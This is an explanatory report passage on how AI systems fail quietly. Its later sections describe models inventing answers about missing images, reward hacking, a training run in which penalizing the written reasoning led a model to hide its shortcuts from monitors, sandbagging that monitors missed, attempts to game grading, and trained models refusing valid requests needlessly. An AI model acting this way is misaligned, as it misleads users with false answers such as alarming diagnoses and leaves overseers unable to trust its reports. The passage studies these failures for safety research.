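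Gabrielson describes an Amazon outage from around 2001. The company's web servers got delivery times from local caches, and if a cache failed, the server would query the main database instead. When the caches all failed at about the same time, every server queried the database at once and overwhelmed it. The whole website went down, and so did Amazon's warehouses, whereas without the fallback customers would have seen pages with no delivery times. Gabrielson recommends making the normal method more reliable instead, or using both methods all the time so that any faults in the fallback show up in everyday work.

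Anthropic's model switching largely meets the second condition. It runs every day, so a fault would probably be noticed quickly. The capacity of the fallback model is a weaker point. Suppose a developer has reserved enough for 8% of requests, and a change to the classifiers makes them flag 30%. The 22% of requests beyond the reserved capacity get refusals, because the API doesn't try a fallback model that is overloaded. Anthropic warns developers about this. It limits the fallback to requests that a classifier has declined. If Fable is overloaded or breaks down, the API returns the error, and the developer decides what to do.

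### Rejecting requests or simplifying answers

An overloaded service without a fallback can protect most of its users by immediately rejecting some requests, which engineers call *load shedding*. Suppose a service can answer 100 requests per second but receives 120, and users give up after ten seconds. If the service accepts every request and answers in order of arrival, the queue grows by 20 requests every second. After 50 seconds it holds 1,000 requests, and a new one has to wait ten seconds. From then on, the machines work at full speed on answers for users who have already left. If the service had rejected 20 requests per second from the start, it could have answered the other 100 in time.

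Rejected users tend to try again, so the error message should tell them, or their software, how long to wait. The service also has to reject requests with little computation, before the heavy processing begins. Load shedding, like the spending ceilings that halt agents, works regardless of what caused the excess load.

The alternative is to give some people a simpler answer. If a smaller model needs a quarter of the computation, the same service could send 27 of the 120 requests to it and the other 93 to the main model, for a total workload equal to 99.75 main-model requests. So 27 people get a weaker answer, whereas load shedding would leave 20 people with none. For a recipe or a first draft, the simpler answer is clearly better. For a question about drug doses it may not be, since someone who gets a rejection at least knows to ask elsewhere. A stock reply like those early assistants gave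 would take even less computation, but it's little better than an error message and can be mistaken for an answer.

Anthropic says it never lowers the quality of its models because of demand or server load. It did once lower quality to save users time. In March 2026, it changed Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because the models had sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits for most tasks. Claude Code displayed a notice about the change, and users could reverse it with one command.

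Users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added a notice at startup and made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium. After about five weeks the company restored the higher default, because customers had said they preferred the slower setting as the default and would choose the faster one themselves for simple tasks.

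## Whether smooth failure hides deeper misbehavior

Users received a notice when Anthropic shortened Claude Code's reasoning. Most weak answers come without one, and people disagree about how much that matters.

### Two views of fluent answers

Developers tend to regard partial, fluent answers as progress. In September 2026 OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra uses context to fill routine gaps in a request and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. If the user doesn't reply, it continues with sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits before making consequential decisions. On this view, most odd inputs are small slips, such as a typo or a forgotten detail, and an error message is unhelpful if the system could have worked out what the person meant.

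Critics reply that a fluent answer lacks the warning an error message gave. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, point out that the person checking a radiology report or an invoice often hasn't seen the model's input. Such checks take little effort only if the output shows when evidence is missing.

Suppose an old program handles 60 of 100 odd requests correctly and shows an error message for the other 40. A new one answers all 100 and gets 95 right. Staff using the old program have to handle just those 40 requests by hand. The new program makes only five mistakes, but staff have to check all 100 answers to find them.

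Both sides would accept a partial answer with a clear warning. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5 system card, a report on the model's testing and risks, that it had trained GPT-5 to "fail gracefully", and it rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete a task. Much of the dispute is therefore about how models behave when they fail.

### Puzzles with more and more moves

If performance declines gradually, users may see small errors before large ones and become more careful. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how reasoning models decline on four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk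 roughly doubles the minimum number of moves.

The researchers ran each model 25 times on each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. Accuracy declined gradually as the puzzles grew, then collapsed to almost zero beyond a size that differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle nearly every time, but models began to fail at around eight disks. The amount of reasoning grew with puzzle size until shortly before the collapse, then shrank, although most replies were well below the length limit. Giving the models the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help.

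Part of the sudden drop could come from how the puzzle grows. The table shows the chance of a perfect solution for an imaginary model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time.

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

The model is equally reliable on every move, but its success rate falls from 77% to 2% when the puzzle gains four disks. A steady rate of small errors can look like a collapse if the tester counts only perfect solutions.

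This explanation doesn't fit all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. In River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people who can't all be left together, it made only about four valid moves and failed even with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web.

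A reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), attributed much of the collapse to the length of the required output. The solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves. Listing them at five tokens per move would take about 164,000 tokens, but Shojaee and colleagues allowed about 64,000. When asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 wrote one with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens.

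The limit can't explain failures on smaller puzzles, because at the same rate a list for eight disks takes only about 1,300 tokens. The reply also describes its tests as preliminary. Still, the two sets of results are compatible, because the models could write down a well-known procedure but not reliably carry it out by hand for hundreds of steps.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also points out that some of the puzzles had no solution. The right response to those was to say so, but a test that checks only for a valid list of moves can't give credit for that. The three-pair River Crossing puzzle does have a solution, so this objection doesn't explain every failure either. The paper interprets the shorter reasoning near the collapse as a hint that the models implicitly recognized they could not finish. If so, unusually short reasoning might serve as a warning, but only to someone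 who knows how long it should have been.

The dispute is about models from 2025. An agent in 2026 can write the program, run it and return the moves, so the puzzle sizes at which the older models failed are poor evidence of where current systems fail.

An abrupt collapse also gives little warning by itself. Shojaee and colleagues used a simulator to find the first illegal move, but a reader would see little difference between a correct list of 1,023 moves and one with a mistake at move 100. People often accept wrong answers from language models even on questions they know to be hard.

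### Questions about images that aren't there

Removing an image is a simple way to test whether a model signals failure, because nobody can answer a question about a particular chart without seeing it. For the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, OpenAI removed all the charts from CharXiv, a collection of questions about scientific charts. It also disabled browsing tools and set programming tasks with obstacles that the model could not remove. The table shows the rate of deception, which OpenAI defines as misrepresenting the model's internal reasoning or actions.

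| Test | o3 | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chart questions without the charts | 87% | 9% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Programming tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on similar situations, so the improvement shows that developers can teach a model to signal failures they have thought of. The evidence that this improvement extends to other kinds of failure is weaker. On AbstentionBench, GPT-5 abstained on 53% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 44% for o3.

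The improvement did not last in later models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 was more willing than earlier models to invent answers about missing images. OpenAI traced this partly to prompts with strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer", and separated the results for those prompts from the rest.

| Test, from OpenAI's December 2025 results | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
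|---|---|---|
| Missing charts, strict output rules | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing charts, lenient output rules | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Sample of real use | 7.7% | 1.6% |

A model that may output only an integer has no permitted way to report that the chart is missing. GPT-5.2 usually followed the rule and gave a number. Developers can avoid this conflict by allowing a special value for "no answer". But GPT-5.2 still answered 54% of the questions under lenient rules, so the format explains only part of this behavior. The first row is not comparable with the 9% for GPT-5, because in the later test OpenAI measured whether the model attempted an answer.

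The rate in real use fell sharply over the same period. Most people who ask about a chart attach it, so an average over ordinary traffic can improve greatly without showing that a model has become worse at handling a rare fault.

Other companies' models have the same weakness. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from questions in 20 categories. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt included extra instructions of a kind common in AI testing, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a *mirage* because the model invents the whole image rather than just a detail in a real one.

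The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to make a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image without supplying the images, 200 times for each kind. It named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or made no diagnosis. Common diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, the model could therefore give an alarming diagnosis without having seen it.

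This hardly shows in accuracy scores. On six widely used tests, four leading models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without seeing any images, so a model that normally scores 80% might still score 60%. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. It learned to exploit clues in the wording and beat both the leading models and human radiologists on that test. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it scored lower than when they left the image out without comment. A developer who compared models by accuracy alone could choose the one that is worse at noticing missing images.

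### Teaching a model to notice

Ahmed and colleagues explain mirages by what training rewards. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the answer, and let *H* measure the remaining uncertainty. The most that a model can gain in ordinary training by using the image is

*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*),

which is the uncertainty about the answer that the image removes once the question is known. Suppose the answer is always yes or no and the image settles it. If the question contains no clue, the image removes one bit of uncertainty. If the answer to such questions is yes 99% of the time, it removes only 0.08 bits, so a model that ignores the image does almost as well in training as one that uses it. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so nothing penalizes the model for answering without one.

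In its main stage, the proposed remedy trains the model on each question with the right image, and also with a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind. The model learns to answer only when the image is right and to decline otherwise. When Ahmed and colleagues tried this with ten models, the rate of mirages on blank and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining mirages involved wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's scan.

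However, the trained models also declined some questions that came with the right image. In four training runs of one model, they declined between 3.5% and 25% of such questions. Suppose 1% of 10,000 requests arrive with a bad image and training cuts the mirage rate from 60% to 10%. Training prevents 50 invented answers but causes between about 350 and 2,500 needless refusals. That may be worthwhile in a hospital but hardly in an app that identifies garden plants. If the image is missing, an ordinary program can easily detect that before the model runs.

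### A penalty that hid shortcuts

Developers sometimes look for misbehavior in a reasoning model's written reasoning, which may include things the model leaves out of its answer. OpenAI's figure of 1.6% for GPT-5.2 in real use comes from monitors that read this reasoning. Such monitoring works only if the misbehavior appears in the reasoning.

An accident at Google showed how training can remove those mentions. Models that learn by trial and error sometimes find ways to earn a high score without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. For instance, a model asked for a program that sorts lists might write one that only prints the answers the tests expect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

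Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. They come from a small run that did not contribute to any production model, so they don't describe Gemini 4 itself. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

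The model took more shortcuts under the penalty, even though its reasoning mentioned cheating far less. A developer who only searched the reasoning for talk of cheating might have concluded that the penalty had taught the model to cheat less. If the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start, a 26% rise would mean 126 in a similar batch at the end. About 11 would not have been mentioned in the reasoning at the start and about 46 at the end, so the number hidden from a reader of the reasoning would have quadrupled.

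An employer who fined workers for reporting accidents would get the same kind of statistics, because workers would report fewer accidents even though the factory was no safer.

In a comparable Google run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, but it is one comparison between small runs, and larger models or other penalties might give different numbers. Google cites the episode as an example of why it avoids penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning.

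A model's reasoning can be uninformative even without an accident of this kind. In April 2026 OpenAI added tests to its GPT-5.2 report, including tests for *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming. Staff inspected cases that a monitor had missed and found some in which the model clearly stated in its reasoning that it should not use a hint, yet was more likely to choose a wrong answer. OpenAI considered these genuine cases that a monitor could not have caught from the reasoning.

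### Accidents and consistent errors

A hidden failure is more worrying if it always pushes in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' errors are by asking each question many times. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much the answers scatter around that average. *Incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 when the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

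Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10, and three models answer it four times each.

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

The first two models have the same total error, but asking the same question twice could reveal errors only in the second. Averaging several answers reduces scatter but not bias. If the third model's user averaged four independent answers, the variance would fall from 4 to 1, but the bias² would stay at 4. An agent usually can't use this remedy because its actions, such as sending a payment, can't be repeated and averaged.

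Multiple-choice answers have no average in the ordinary sense, so the researchers used a version of the formula based on probabilities for those questions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became.

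Harder questions also lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty might have explained the link between length and incoherence. To check this, Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but incoherence was substantially higher in the longer one. Yet giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in all but Claude Sonnet 4. Incoherence may therefore be partly a cause of the extra length, since a model whose reasoning has become confused is also likely to write more.

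Model size had no consistent effect on incoherence. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed the same or rose, though that trend was noisy. A model can improve overall even as its incoherence rises. If its bias² falls from 8 to 1 and its variance from 4 to 2, its total error drops from 12 to 3 while its incoherence rises from 33% to 67%.

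Hägele and colleagues conclude from this that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. They imagine an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

They also qualify that conclusion. Measuring bias requires a known correct answer, so the method is of limited use for studying open-ended tasks or hidden objectives. They believe the training goals behind their tasks were reasonably well specified. Where developers reward the wrong thing, they expect bias to dominate as models improve, so they consider research on reward hacking relatively more important. They did not investigate why incoherence grows, and they did the research in the summer of 2025, so it covers no later models.

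High variance is also compatible with purposeful misbehavior. A model that cheats on a random half of its attempts has scattered results, even though it cheats for the same purpose each time. A chatbot that always gives last year's voting rules is consistent but has no hidden goal. The split measures how regular the errors are, so identifying their cause requires separate evidence.

### Ignorance, broken parts and wrong objectives

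A model asked to read a figure off a chart might reply "42%" when the chart shows 35%. It may have misread the chart, or it may never have received it because the upload failed. Or training may have taught it that giving a definite number earns more reward than admitting it can't tell. The user sees the same reply in all three cases, but each needs a different fix.

Researchers have repeatedly shown that fluent answers can hide a language model's lack of information. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for the same person. Developers can measure how often this happens by asking questions whose answers they know.

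The evidence that smooth output can hide a broken component is just as firm. It includes the missing charts, the disabled browsing tools and the gray failures in Anthropic's service, which users noticed before the company's checks detected them. Damage can also raise the cost of a task without making the answer wrong, as when the altered tools made agents use hundreds of times the usual number of tokens on tasks they completed correctly.

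The most direct test for a broken component is to remove it. Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers with and without images, because a model whose answers hardly change is not using them. *Mirage Probes* (2026) makes this comparison because the output alone isn't enough to tell whether the model relied on an image, even when one is present.

It is harder to establish that a model is pursuing the wrong objective, and the missing-image results alone are not enough. OpenAI counted o3's answers as deception, but Ahmed and colleagues can explain such answers by training that never included a missing image. GPT-5.2 gave these answers more often under strict output rules, which suggests a third cause, a conflict between following instructions and declining to answer.

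Reward hacking is clearer evidence, because the model raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. It occurred in Google's small run, and *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports it consistently across a range of openly available models. In some tests, those models also misbehaved badly in ways unrelated to the shortcuts, but in others they did not. It is well established that models learn to hack rewards, but less certain how often this spreads to their other behavior.

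The idea that a model in general use hides a lasting goal its developers did not intend behind helpful answers remains only a suspicion. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Such results count against the suspicion, but only for situations like those in the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that a lack of observed failures in its own alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.
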